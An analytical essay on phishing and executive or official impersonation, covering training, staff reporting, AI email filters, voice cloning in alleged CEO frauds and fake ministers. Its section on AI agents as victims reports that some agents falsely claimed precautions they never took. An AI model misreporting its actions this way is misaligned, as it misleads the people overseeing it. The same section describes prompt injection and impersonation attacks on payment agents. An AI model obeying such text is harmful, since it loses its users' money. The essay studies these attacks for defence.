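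One reason is that few employees read the training pages. More than half of the visits lasted under ten seconds, and employees completed the training in only 24% of cases. People who finished an interactive version had 19% lower odds of later clicking a phishing link than those who received it but did not finish. The training may have helped them, or careful people may be more likely to finish it. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because people who finished the non-interactive version did no better than those who did not.

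Training seems to have done harm in the company that Lain and colleagues studied. Employees assigned to it clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 times for an equally large group without it. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe, so some may have concluded that the company was catching the dangerous emails for them. The training was voluntary, and a compulsory version might work better.

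Warnings had a much larger effect. A short banner saying that an email looked suspicious cut clicks by about two thirds, from 3,964 to 1,427, and a longer banner that gave reasons did about as well. But the company put these banners only on its simulated phishing emails, so employees never saw one on a genuine email. In normal use, false alarms would teach some people to ignore the banners. Software must also flag an email as suspicious before it can add a banner, and the filter in Braunschweig flagged almost none.

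### How one early report protects others

An institution can survive many individual mistakes if somebody reports a phishing email soon enough. The IT department can then find similar messages, delete them from every mailbox and block the link before more colleagues click it.

Lain and colleagues tested this by giving employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. Employees reported 9.4% of the simulated phishing emails, nearly twice the 5% assumed in the earlier scale calculation. About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of delivery and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the 15 months.

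The paper applies these figures to a company where 100 employees receive the same phishing email. It estimates that between 8 and 25 of them would report it, with at least one report in the first five minutes "with high probability". If people report independently, the probability of a report in those five minutes is 57% with 8 reports and 93% with 25. Within half an hour, it is at least 94% in both cases.

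A larger attack is detected faster because more people can report it. If 3,310 people received one campaign and reported it at the company's rate, about 310 would do so, roughly 30 of them in the first five minutes. If people clicked on the same schedule as they reported, the IT department could prevent 60% to 70% of the clicks by deleting the emails after half an hour, or about 200 to 230 of the 330 in Braunschweig. It would still have to reset the passwords of the remaining 100 or so victims quickly. It couldn't rely on them to come forward, since only 6% of the company's employees who fell for an email and saw no training page afterwards reported it immediately.

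The button also helped detect real attacks. During the last five months, employees sent in 918 reports of genuine phishing. By searching for similar emails, the researchers identified 252 large campaigns with 28,830 emails, about 31 for every report. Software sorted most of the reports, so IT staff had only about 1.5 emails a day to handle. This worked even though about a third of the emails employees reported were not malicious.

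AI personalisation could weaken this defence. When every recipient gets a different text, a search for similar wording may find only the email that somebody reported. The security team then has to look for other shared features, such as a sender or web domain, which an attacker can also vary at some extra cost. People may also report personalised emails less often. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, among responses other than opening the link, the share choosing to report fell from 37% to 28% as the emails became more personal, while more people chose to delete them.

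Even so, reporting should remain effective against large campaigns. If an attack targeted 100 people in one institution, someone would almost certainly report it, even at the 5% rate assumed earlier. Reporting offers much less protection against an impersonator who writes to a single well-chosen person, since there may be no other recipient to report it.

### AI as a filter

An institution can also have AI read incoming email before its employees do. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 381 emails and asked how suspicious each one was. The model identified 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. It caught every AI-written email. All its misses were among the ordinary phishing emails taken from online databases, 81% of which it caught. These results differ sharply from the Braunschweig filter's, although nobody tested both on the same emails.

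Detection depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o, given the same task, caught only 15% of the AI-written emails that had gone to the volunteers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified all 18 legitimate emails correctly, but 18 are far too few to establish that it rarely raises false alarms. A model that wrongly flagged 15% of genuine mail, too many for any office to work with, would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 18 right. Cost is a smaller obstacle, at $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails, though a defender must pay this for all incoming mail, not only the attacks.

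A model's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models as email assistants that decide alone whether to follow a link. Each model judged 2,000 synthetic emails under ten sets of standing instructions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, let through under 1% of phishing emails when its instructions prioritised security, and 97% when they emphasised efficiency. A company could presumably cause the higher rate by accident if it asked for a fast and helpful assistant.

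Litvak then looked for better instructions. The most successful were to compare the sender's domain with the domain in the link. With these, models caught up to 93.7% of phishing emails, with false alarms on 3.8% of legitimate ones. But this worked partly because nearly all the legitimate emails in the test had matching domains, unlike ordinary office mail. The attacker also controlled both domains, so models could follow the instructions correctly and still be fooled. When the attacker used a single domain for both, the detection rate fell by up to half. When models explained their mistakes, 98% of the explanations were consistent with treating the match as a sign of legitimacy.

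Litvak therefore recommends giving models outside information, such as the domain's age, which would serve much the same purpose as checking through a separate channel.

### AI agents as victims

Companies are starting to let AI agents make payments, so an impersonator may not need to deceive a person. *SEA* (He, Han et al., 2026) tested how agents respond to impersonation in a simulated world of banking, shopping, work and other apps. A second AI model played the impersonator, for instance by posing as a relative who needed money for surgery. Like a human fraudster, it could only send messages. An attack succeeded if the agent paid money without authorisation or gave away sensitive information.

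Impersonators deceived every model at least some of the time. In the Chinese-language tasks, they succeeded in 16.9% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6 and 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the English tasks, which did not include GPT-6, their success rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. These rates are not comparable with click rates, because each attempt was a long conversation in which the impersonator could change tactics after a refusal, and success meant an actual loss.

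The agents rarely checked what they heard. They tended not to call a family member even when that person would have denied the story, and no model verified more than 32% of the claims that the researchers had marked for checking. Some agents also falsely claimed to have taken precautions, such as telling the impersonator that they had called the police, so a manager who read only the conversation would think they had handled it well.

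When the researchers added safety instructions to GPT-5.4, the success rate of the attacks fell from 18.1% to 0.6%. The model still verified only 15.8% of claims, so it seems to have blocked attacks mainly by refusing requests. Because every test task was an attack, the test didn't measure how often the same instructions would make the agent refuse a genuine request. When the impersonator slipped commands aimed at the AI into the conversation, a technique called prompt injection, attacks succeeded 45% of the time despite the instructions. Similar instructions helped GLM-5, a Chinese model, much less, reducing the success rate from 61.8% to 36.9%.

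Agents create a greater risk of correlated failure than human staff do. In the phishing trials, different employees fell for different emails at different times, and some of those who were not deceived warned the rest. Copies of one agent with the same instructions may all accept the same story, and they will not warn anyone unless designed to. He and colleagues found that models differ widely in what deceives them, so using a different model as a second approver might help, provided it does not rely on the first agent's account of the request. A firmer safeguard is for the payment system itself to require a person's approval for any new recipient, so that an impersonator who deceives the agent gets only a payment request that someone still has to check.

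## Cloned executives and the $129 million payment fraud

In most companies, a person still has to approve large payments. On 5 November 2026, US prosecutors made public an alleged fraud that targeted those people. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), a grand jury indictment accuses Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of taking part in a worldwide scheme to defraud companies. Prosecutors allege that between July 2024 and February 2026 the group used AI to pose as chief executives and lawyers, approached thousands of companies and took more than $129 million.

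No court has tried these charges. Police in Spain and the United Kingdom arrested the men between June and September 2026, and the United States has asked for their extradition. Sheetrit's lawyers told CyberScoop, a security news site, that he had no involvement (Kapko, 2026, *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*).

### The steps, as alleged

The group allegedly looked for employees, usually in accounting, with the authority to approve a large wire transfer. According to the indictment, one such employee at a New York investment bank received an email on 8 October 2024 that appeared to come from the chief executive. The email, which the blogger Brinsa quotes in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, said the company needed to "loop you into a deal". It came with a confidentiality agreement and the name of an outside lawyer to call that day.

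The email arrived through an electronic signature service. Companies sign real contracts this way, so the request looked routine. A message from a genuine service also comes from the service's real domain and contains a link that matches it, so it would pass the domain comparison that worked best in Litvak's tests of AI email assistants.

Next, the group would try to get the employee on a phone or video call, using AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The "chief executive" then referred the employee to the lawyer, played by another member of the group, who explained the deal and eventually told the employee which account to send the money to. Prosecutors say the group controlled accounts in nine countries and converted the proceeds to cryptocurrency.

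### Why the false lawyer defeats an ordinary check

An employee who doubts a request from the boss may want to ask somebody else, and an outside lawyer seems a good choice because lawyers have professional duties and work for a different organisation. The group generally used the names of real lawyers, often at one of the world's 50 largest firms, so an employee who searched for the name would probably find the real lawyer. But the employee had got the contact details from the false chief executive, so calling the supposed lawyer did not check the request through a separate channel.

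A confirmation is evidence that a deal is genuine only if false deals are less likely to be confirmed than genuine ones. Suppose the employee thinks there is a 20% chance of fraud, and that an independent lawyer would confirm 95% of genuine deals but only 5% of false ones. A confirmation would then cut the chance of fraud to about 1%. But a lawyer who is part of the fraud confirms every false deal, so the chance of fraud after the call is still about 20%, while the employee, who thinks the lawyer is independent, is almost certain that the deal is real.

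The false lawyer could also discourage the employee from consulting colleagues by making it feel like disobeying the boss and perhaps breaking the law. Prosecutors say Soall posed mainly as lawyers from the United Kingdom and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". The lawyer was to explain that the company being acquired was publicly listed, which made secrecy a legal matter, and to mention insider trading. If the employee asked whether any colleagues had signed the confidentiality agreement, the lawyer was to reply that the chief executive had expected the question and that the answer was "not yet".

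People had to do much of the alleged work, including choosing the employees, writing the script, playing the lawyers and moving the money. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), which summarises the government's announcement, says that officials did not name the tools or explain how the imitation worked. Hazan and Sheetrit allegedly laundered the proceeds. Prosecutors quote Hazan as boasting that he had laundered money since 1994, including more than $400 million in the past three years. A boast is weak evidence, but if this one is roughly true, most of the $400 million came from other crimes, and the alleged fraud relied on a laundering business that began long before voice cloning.

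A small team could have emailed even that many targets by hand, without AI. The alleged scheme ran for 20 months, or about 435 working days, so 2,000 targets would mean fewer than five new emails a day, and 5,000 would mean about twelve.

### How many companies paid

Prosecutors have not said how many companies paid, so the success rate can only be estimated. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) gives exact sums for six victims, ranging from $2,684,580 for a bank in Rhode Island to $11,578,474 for a financial technology company in the United Kingdom. The other four were hospital systems in Missouri and California, a mutual fund company in Massachusetts and a pet food company in Florida.

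Kapko lists a seventh loss, of $2.8 million, at a New York investment company, but this appears to be a mistake. Edelson (2026), in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*, reports that the company's operations department stopped the payment, and Brinsa's account of the indictment matches this.

The six losses total about $31.9 million, an average of $5.3 million. If the unnamed victims lost the same amount on average, about 24 companies paid. Counting the New York payment as a loss would lower the average to $5 million and raise the estimate to 26. But prosecutors may well have chosen their largest cases as examples. If so, every unnamed victim lost less than the Rhode Island bank, and at least 37 of them must have paid to account for the remaining $97 million, bringing the total to at least 43. If the unnamed victims lost $1 million each, the total would be about 103.

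The number of targets is just as uncertain, because "thousands" could mean 2,000 or many more. The table shows how the success rate depends on both unknowns.

| Average loss of unnamed victims | Companies that paid | Success rate with 2,000 targets | Success rate with 5,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.3 million | 24 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| $2.7 million | 43 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| $1 million | 103 | 5.2% | 2.1% |

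If the allegations are true, it seems most likely that around 1% or 2% of the targeted companies paid, close to the 2% of known targets who paid the fake French defence minister. The proceeds would still average about $65,000 per target if there were 2,000 targets, or $26,000 if there were 5,000, which is a lot for a fraud that begins with an email.

This is the rate per company approached. The rate per conversation could be much higher, because an employee who deleted the first email never heard a cloned voice. To measure how persuasive the voices were, researchers would need to know how many employees replied, signed the agreement, spoke to each impostor and then authorised a payment, and how many payments were stopped or recovered. The group's messages and call records might supply the figures for the early stages, and a full list of victims would replace the guesswork in the table. A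 court will need such a list if it convicts the men and orders them to compensate the victims.

### False meetings at Arup and in Singapore

Arup, a British engineering firm, was the victim of the faked video meeting mentioned earlier. In early 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong office received an email, supposedly from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fake. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five bank accounts.

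As with the false lawyer, the extra people on the call seemed to confirm the request, although they all came from the same source. Milgram's experiments and the simulated hospital emergencies suggest that a group may also make an employee less willing to object. But the firm had repeated chances to notice the fraud, because the money went out in 15 transfers averaging about $1.7 million each. A call to the real head office after the first transfer would have saved more than 90% of the money.

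In the Singapore case, the scammers impersonated heads of government and state. According to the Singapore Police Force (2026), the victim received a WhatsApp message with a photograph of Wong Hong Kuan, the secretary to the cabinet, and an invitation to a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. An email asked for urgent funding related to the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz and included a forged letter of guarantee promising that the government would repay the money within 15 business days. The victim signed a confidentiality agreement and joined a Zoom call.

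*Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise* (Beltran, 2026) lists fake versions of the prime minister, the president, a cabinet minister and foreign dignitaries among the call's participants. After the call, a fake lawyer took over and the victim lost S$4.9 million ($3.8 million). The fraud closely resembles that of the fake French minister, including the forged papers about repayment. The victim was again an individual, which suggests that there may have been no second person to approve the payment.

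Police later obtained a recording of the meeting and found that the speakers' videos were apparently pre-recorded, all the speech came through a single account, and the background was distorted, according to the financial news site Caproasia. Hong Kong police likewise thought the fraudsters had prepared the Arup meeting from existing videos. A participant in either call could probably have exposed it by asking an unexpected question. Neither victim seems to have done so, and a junior person in a meeting with a prime minister or several executives is not expected to say much. Fintech News Singapore reports that the police also noted the fraudsters seemed to prefer business people who had dealt with officials before. Such people would find an invitation from the cabinet secretary unusual but plausible.

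### Two attempts that failed

In July 2024, an executive at the Italian carmaker Ferrari received WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, Bloomberg reported. The impostor then called him, using a convincing copy of Vigna's voice, including his southern Italian accent. The executive noticed a slight mechanical quality and asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days before, and the caller hung up.

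The question worked because the answer was not on the internet and the caller could not look it up in the company's records. It would have worked just as well against a flawless clone. But the executive had to become suspicious first and know Vigna well enough to ask about something private. An accounts clerk who has never met the chief executive could not do the same.

In the New York attempt, the employee believed the story and authorised a transfer of about $2.85 million, but the back office stopped it. According to Brinsa, the indictment does not explain why. Perhaps someone questioned the new recipient, or the payment lacked a document. Whatever the reason, a person who had not been on the calls could still refuse to send the money. About a month later, the bank in Rhode Island lost a similar sum to the same alleged method.

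### How well people detect clones

Asking employees to listen more carefully is unlikely to help much. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

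Nadine Lavan and colleagues, in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), found an even smaller difference. Their listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the human recordings to be human. Suppose an office with listeners like these received 1,000 calls, one of them fake. They would suspect about 380 genuine calls and have a 42% chance of suspecting the fake one. A call they suspected would have about a 1 in 900 chance of being fake, barely higher than the 1 in 1,000 chance for any call.

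Fake still images are no easier to detect. Katie Gray and colleagues reported in 2025 that people with ordinary face-recognition ability identified only 31% of AI-generated faces as artificial. Five minutes of training raised this to 51%, which is no better than guessing.

Fakes could be easier or harder to detect on a call at work than in these experiments. The listeners mostly heard short clips of strangers, while someone who talks to the chief executive every week might notice a wrong phrase or joke. But the participants knew that some voices or faces were fake, they were in no hurry, and the software has improved since. A company can reasonably teach staff that a familiar voice doesn't prove identity, but it should not expect them to tell which voices are fake.

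### What AI added

Executive impersonation is an old fraud. Gilbert Chikli posed as chief executives, without AI, before the fake-minister fraud. In 2022, which was almost over when ChatGPT was released, the FBI recorded $2.74 billion in losses from business email compromise. The 2025 figure of $3.05 billion is about 11% higher, roughly the increase in US prices over the same period. If easy AI imitation had transformed this crime, losses would probably have risen more, although better defences could have hidden part of the effect.

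Frauds that don't use a faked face also still take more money. In the month Singapore police warned about the Zoom call, fraudsters targeted local companies for more than $40 million in two cases of business email compromise. That is over ten times what the victim of the fake prime minister lost.

However, if the indictment is accurate, the FBI's figure of $30 million for AI-related business email compromise in 2025 is probably far too low. The alleged group alone took about $77 million that year if its income was steady. The two figures do not cover the same cases, since some of the group's victims were outside the United States and others may never have complained to the FBI, but a true total as low as $30 million still seems unlikely.

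AI's clearest contribution is that people who know the executive can no longer rely on a call to expose an impostor. Without a clone, a fraudster had to stay on email, claim a bad line, or choose an employee who had never heard the boss speak. With a clone, the fraudster can offer a call as proof, and an employee who sensibly asks for one becomes more confident that the request is real. The Arup employee's initial suspicion disappeared this way. AI matters less for the false lawyer, because the employee doesn't know the lawyer's voice and a human with a good script can play the part.

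The published figures don't show how many of the alleged victims would have paid after an email and an ordinary phone call. Prosecutors say the group imitated the chief executive's face only in some calls. If the records show which victims heard a clone, comparing their payment rate with that of the other victims would give a first estimate of how much the technology helped. That estimate could be biased, because the group may have saved its best imitations for its most promising targets.

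### Controls that work against a perfect imitation

An employee can call the chief executive on the number in the company directory, and call the lawyer through the law firm's main switchboard. The fraudster is using a real lawyer's identity, so the second call will reach someone who has never heard of the deal. Even if the confidentiality agreement is genuine, the calls reveal nothing, because the chief executive and the lawyer supposedly know about the transaction already. A company could say so in its payment rules, which would remove the best excuse for not checking.

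As Brinsa recommends, someone who was not on the calls should also confirm the receiving account, using information the callers did not supply. A second approver should ask the company's own legal department for the purchase contract, or look for the board's approval, because relying on the first employee's word adds no protection. A large acquisition would normally leave such records, but the only records of an invented one are the papers that came with the request.

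Delay helps because the fraud has to go undetected until the money is gone. A company can hold every large payment to a new recipient for one day and automatically notify the chief executive and the head of finance. The fraudster then has to keep the employee from talking for another day and hope that two people outside the conversation ignore the notice. At an interest rate of 5%, holding $5 million for a day costs about $685. If the delay would reliably expose a fraud, it pays for itself if at least one in 7,300 such payments is fraudulent. Missed deadlines can cost far more than interest, so a company needs a faster route for real emergencies, but that route should require an extra check.

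Employees also have to follow these rules when a boss is impatient. In Hofling's hospital, the ban on telephone orders broke down under pressure from impatient doctors. A chief executive who complains about being called back makes the accounts department more likely to obey the next impostor. Brinsa argues that an employee who holds a payment should be able to count on the company's support even if the caller turns out to be genuine.

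Once the victim has sent the money, recalling or freezing it depends on somebody noticing the fraud quickly. A false confidentiality agreement delays discovery, because the victim may not mention the deal to anyone for weeks. Converting the money to cryptocurrency also shortens the time available to recover it.

Stolen money can still be recovered across borders. The Singapore Police Force's *USD 12.8 Million Recovered From Business Email Compromise Scam* (October 2026) reports that the force, the bank OCBC and the Cambodian police together recovered $12.8 million after a single fraud, more than three times the loss in the Zoom case.

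## Impersonated ministers and senior officials

Most of the impostors described so far wanted money, even those who posed as ministers. Since at least 2023, others have posed as senior US officials to get contacts, documents and access to accounts, and a government may not notice that it has lost these. Some have reached people who make high-level government decisions, so their attempts are also evidence about whether impersonation can change what a government does.

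### The false secretary of state

In June 2025 someone posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The impostor used text messages and an AI copy of Rubio's voice. Security Management's *Impersonator Used AI to Mimic U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's Voice* reports that the State Department warned its staff in a cable on 3 July. US authorities did not know at the time who was responsible.

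The account's display name looked like an email address, though the address did not work. Signal users choose their own display names, so anyone could have chosen it. The choice of app probably helped more, because Rubio and other senior US officials used Signal and a message there was not suspicious in itself. Hofling's "Dr Smith" had a similar advantage, because real doctors also gave orders by telephone.

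The cable gave the likely aim as "gaining access to information or accounts", according to Axios' *Rubio impersonation campaign underscores broad risk of AI voice scams*. Leah Siskind, an AI researcher at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Security Management that using AI to influence diplomatic relationships and decisions was "a dangerous escalation". The cable supports the narrower reading that the impersonator wanted access, although the department was guessing at the motives of someone it could not identify.

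Neither publication explains how anyone noticed the fraud, and the department declined to give details. None of the five targets is known to have handed anything over, and no government is known to have changed a decision.

### The White House chief of staff's contacts

A few weeks earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported a similar case in which senators, governors and business executives received texts and calls from someone claiming to be Susie Wiles, President Donald Trump's chief of staff. Wiles told colleagues that someone had hacked the contacts on her personal phone, Salon (2025) reported. Her government phone was not the target. FBI officials told the White House that they did not think a foreign nation was involved, according to the Journal's report as quoted by Townhall.

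Some recipients believed the messages, including one that asked for a list of people Trump could pardon. Others became suspicious because the messages did not sound like Wiles and asked questions she could have answered herself, according to the Washington Examiner's *Andy Burnham insists ‘zero consequence’ from falling for Susie Wiles impersonator* (2026). The Daily Wire also lists a request for cash among the warning signs. The impostor reportedly used AI to imitate Wiles's voice, but a convincing imitation does not help much if the questions make recipients suspicious.

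The pardon request comes closest to involving a government decision, but the list would have gone to the impostor, not to Trump. To influence a pardon, the impostor would have had to pose as a trusted senator and send names to the real Wiles. Her stolen contacts would have shown which senators to choose. There is no public sign that anyone tried this.

### How one contact list supplies the next targets

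The FBI had already warned about such messages on 15 May 2025. It said an impostor builds rapport by text or AI-generated voice message, then sends a malicious link, supposedly to move the conversation to another app. Someone who follows the link may lose control of an account. The impostor can then message the victim's contacts, or impersonate one of them to the others.

The FBI first dated the campaign to April 2025, but in December it moved the start back to 2023. CyberScoop reported that the people responsible were still unknown. The bureau's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes impostors who discussed trade and security negotiations, offered meetings with the president, or mentioned a possible seat on a company's board. They then asked for passport copies, money transfers, or a code that would copy the victim's contact list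 to the impostor's device. The requests vary so much that several groups may be using the same method.

Impostors also asked victims to introduce them to someone else. This may be the most useful favour, because the next target hears from a real acquaintance who sincerely vouches for the impostor, who therefore doesn't need a cloned voice to fool that target, at least at first.

A stolen contact list and a stolen account require different defences. The Wiles impersonator had her contacts but wrote from another number, so a recipient could have exposed the fraud by calling the number they already had for her. If an impostor controls the official's real account, such as a hijacked mailbox, the recipient has to verify the message through another channel, such as the official's office telephone.

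By lowering the success rate slightly, a public warning can stop such a campaign from spreading, even if a few people still fall for it. Suppose an impostor writes to 200 contacts from each stolen account, and 1% of them lose their own accounts as a result. Each account then leads to two more, so starting from one account, the impostor has 63 after five rounds. If warnings reduce the success rate to 0.4%, each account leads to an average of 0.8 more, and the total levels off at about five. These numbers are illustrative, and real growth would slow as contact lists overlapped.

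A later FBI notice, *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026), describes a way to get into accounts without stealing passwords. Since late 2025, impostors posing as officials, journalists and other public figures have sent prominent people and their families links to what looks like a shared file. The victim logs in on a genuine page, such as Microsoft's or Google's, and then clicks "Allow", which gives the impostor's app access to the victim's emails and files.

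A passkey would not prevent this, because the login is real. Changing the password does not help either, since the app keeps its access until the victim removes it in the account's security settings. An impostor could read an official's mail for months, though this access alone would not amount to lasting control.

### A reply from the British prime minister

In August 2026 Politico reported that Andy Burnham, who had become British prime minister on 20 July, had exchanged messages with another Wiles impersonator. A British official confirmed this in The New York Times' *British leader exchanged texts with someone posing as Trump’s chief of staff* (2026), saying that Burnham had sent a few insignificant messages, quickly grown suspicious and reported the exchange to security authorities.

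The British embassy in Washington raised the matter with the White House, fearing that someone had hacked Wiles again. NOTUS's *UK Prime Minister Texted With a Susie Wiles Impersonator* reports that a White House official said the incident did not involve hacking her devices. This does not explain how the impostor reached Burnham. The Jerusalem Post's *UK Prime Minister Burnham messaged someone posing as top Donald Trump aide* reports that the personal numbers of at least three of his ministers later appeared online, but nobody has publicly established a connection.

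ThePrint's *Andy Burnham was texting a fake Trump chief of staff* (2026) dates the first messages to before Burnham took office, whereas The New York Times calls the timing unclear. If ThePrint is right, the messages began before he had a prime minister's staff to check them, and he may have brought an apparently established contact into the job. He was also new to the real Wiles's circle. Macky Sall could expose the false Le Drian by a single pronoun because he knew the real one well, but a new leader knows few counterparts that well.

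Burnham told reporters that the exchange was "of zero consequence", as quoted in STV News' *Burnham says he is not embarrassed about exchange with Trump aide impersonator*. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the government has not published the messages. An impostor would learn from even a trivial reply that the number was right and that the prime minister would answer Wiles there. But his account is plausible. The contact never went beyond text, and he and Trump had spoken directly by phone, so he did not depend on the impostor to learn what the White House wanted. No British decision is known to have changed as a result. No public evidence shows that the impostor used AI, and a few short texts would hardly require it.

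James MacCleary, a Liberal Democrat member of parliament, called the incident "an unacceptable breach", argued that routine precautions had apparently failed, and asked parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee to investigate. Those precautions may have failed when Burnham first replied, but he then reported the exchange. Few of the deceived employees in Lain and colleagues' study did so promptly. Ministers who expect ridicule for reporting a mistake might reasonably decide not to report the next one.

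Earlier British hoaxes went further, and none is reported to have used AI. In 2018 Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, spent 18 minutes on the phone with a hoaxer posing as the prime minister of Armenia, discussing Vladimir Putin and the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. In 2022 someone pretending to be Ukraine's prime minister reached two cabinet ministers, Ben Wallace and Priti Patel. In 2024 David Cameron, then foreign secretary, had a video call and exchanged texts with someone posing as Petro Poroshenko, a former president of Ukraine.

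Official channels don't guarantee that a caller is genuine, either. In 1998 the impressionist Jon Culshaw called Downing Street posing as William Hague, the leader of the opposition, and the switchboard put him through to Tony Blair, who recognised the joke at once. An office is safer taking a message and calling back on a number from its own directory.

### Fewer than ten AI policy experts

The campaign that the security company Proofpoint disclosed in autumn 2026 was much more selective. Hackers posed as Lynne Parker, a former deputy head of the White House science and technology office, and as a senior employee of the AI company Anthropic. *Chinese hackers impersonate US official to gather intelligence on AI policy* (The News International, 2026) reports fewer than ten targets. They worked on subjects including AI regulation and export controls at think tanks, universities and other organisations.

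The emails proposed joint work on AI and then led recipients to websites that stole passwords. Proofpoint said it was confident that the group was aligned with the Chinese government, citing the group's targets, the technical traces it left and evidence from other companies. The Chinese embassy did not respond to the reports. Parker was not surprised that someone would seek US policy plans this way, "if that indeed was" the objective.

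A group this small can be enough for a spy. If nine people each clicked at the 24% rate of the human-written emails in Braunschweig, the chance of at least one click would be about 92%. Staff reporting would offer little protection if each target worked at a different institution, because no colleague would have received the same email. A click gives the attacker less than a stolen password does, and these experts may have been warier than university employees in general. But AI saves the attacker very little work here, because a person can easily write emails to so few targets.

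Policy researchers are useful targets because officials consult them, and their employers often lack the security staff that a ministry has. Their emails might reveal which export controls an agency was considering, or how strongly it would defend them. A stolen account would also let a spy write to officials as a trusted adviser. The News International does not report whether any target gave up a password, and nothing published connects the campaign to a change in US policy. If the campaign succeeded, it most likely gave China advance knowledge of American plans, which could help it in negotiations without changing any American decision.

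### Why a false order is harder to carry out

An impostor who wants a file needs only one person to send it, but an order usually has to pass through other people before it is carried out. The first four requests in this table resemble those the FBI has described. The other entries reflect typical practice in a government office, not the rules of any one country.

| Request | Who can grant it | Who else would see it | Can the institution undo it? |
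|---|---|---|---|
| A login code | The recipient alone | Usually nobody | It can cut off access, but the impostor keeps what they have read |
| A passport copy | The recipient alone | Usually nobody | No |
| An introduction | The recipient alone | The person introduced | Partly, by warning that person |
| A payment | At least two people | Accounts staff and the bank | Sometimes, if someone notices quickly |
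| A change of policy | A minister, through officials | Officials, lawyers and other departments | Usually, before it takes effect |

Suppose someone impersonating Rubio phones an ambassador and orders the embassy to drop an American objection in a trade negotiation. The ambassador would normally expect the instruction in writing through the State Department's system. The negotiators would ask how much they could concede, and the department's trade specialists would want to know why the policy had changed. Most of these questions would go to people who work with Rubio. Even if everyone in the embassy believed the caller, the other government might mention the concession to Washington.

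The impostor therefore has to deceive many people, some of whom can speak to the real official at any time. A cloned voice helps with the first call but doesn't stop them from checking with the official afterwards. Handing over a login code prompts no such checks, and the code's owner may never think about it again.

Some orders lack this protection. A press officer can publish a statement within minutes, and a guard can open a gate. The false police officer exploited the same gap in American restaurants. Governments need the strongest checks on orders that one person can carry out at once and nobody can fully reverse.

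### What personal phones remove

A message sent to a minister's personal phone may not be seen by an assistant or recorded by a department. Axios notes that government phones usually have stronger tools for confirming identity and run on private networks. Wiles's case began with a personal phone, and the FBI's notices describe impostors who ask almost immediately to move to an encrypted app. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the conversation but doesn't confirm the other person's identity.

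The UK government's *Using non-corporate communication channels (e.g. WhatsApp, private email, SMS) for government business* (2023) allows the use of such channels with restrictions. Officials must not use them for secret material. They may discuss significant government business on a privately managed phone only in exceptional circumstances, and should report it when they do. The guidance advises ministers to consider adding their private office staff to message groups so that the staff can save important information.

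These rules are mainly meant to protect information and keep records. They include no procedure for checking who sent a message, though adding staff to a group could provide a check, since a second person would read the messages and might know the real sender's office. A private conversation between two leaders' circles would have no such reader. The guidance also excludes political and personal conversations until they "drift" into government business. An impostor can begin by congratulating the recipient on an election victory, and the recipient may already trust the contact by the time the conversation turns to government business.

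The guidance suggests considering a move to a government system when a conversation becomes more significant. The move can also serve as an identity check if the recipient chooses the new channel. A minister who asks staff to call the White House through the embassy will reach the real chief of staff, or someone who works for her. If the sender chooses the channel, switching to it doesn't confirm who they are, and may be how an impostor takes over an account.

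Civil Service World's *Ministers launch review of ‘non-corporate comms channels’ in government* reports that in July 2026 the UK government appointed Anthony Finkelstein, a former national security science adviser, to review the use of private channels. He is due to report in early 2027. The government's *Terms of Reference for an Independent Review* covers threats to the security and integrity of communications, such as interception and hacked devices. Whoever impersonated Wiles may have needed neither, so the review would be more useful if it also covered how ministers confirm a new contact's identity.

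A complete ban on private apps would probably fail, because foreign leaders and their aides use them and quick informal contact is useful. A narrower rule might work better. Ministers could chat on any app, but staff would have to confirm a new number before the first reply, and nobody would act on a request until it arrived through an official channel. The extra work would be small, because few people are senior enough to plausibly text a prime minister, as the US president's chief of staff might.

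### Failures become public more easily

These cases cannot show how often impersonations of officials succeed. The record of the strip-search hoaxes omits many refusals, but the record of espionage tends to omit successes. A target who spots an impostor can warn others, and a hoaxer who wants to embarrass a minister will publish the recording. But a spy who has gained access to an account has good reason to keep quiet, and the victim may not know about it.

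Even failed attempts often become public only by accident. The Rubio cable reached the press through a leak, and unnamed sources revealed the Wiles and Burnham cases. The British government publicised the Cameron call itself, but it did so to pre-empt any manipulation of the video by the hoaxers, whom the Foreign Office called "clearly Russian".

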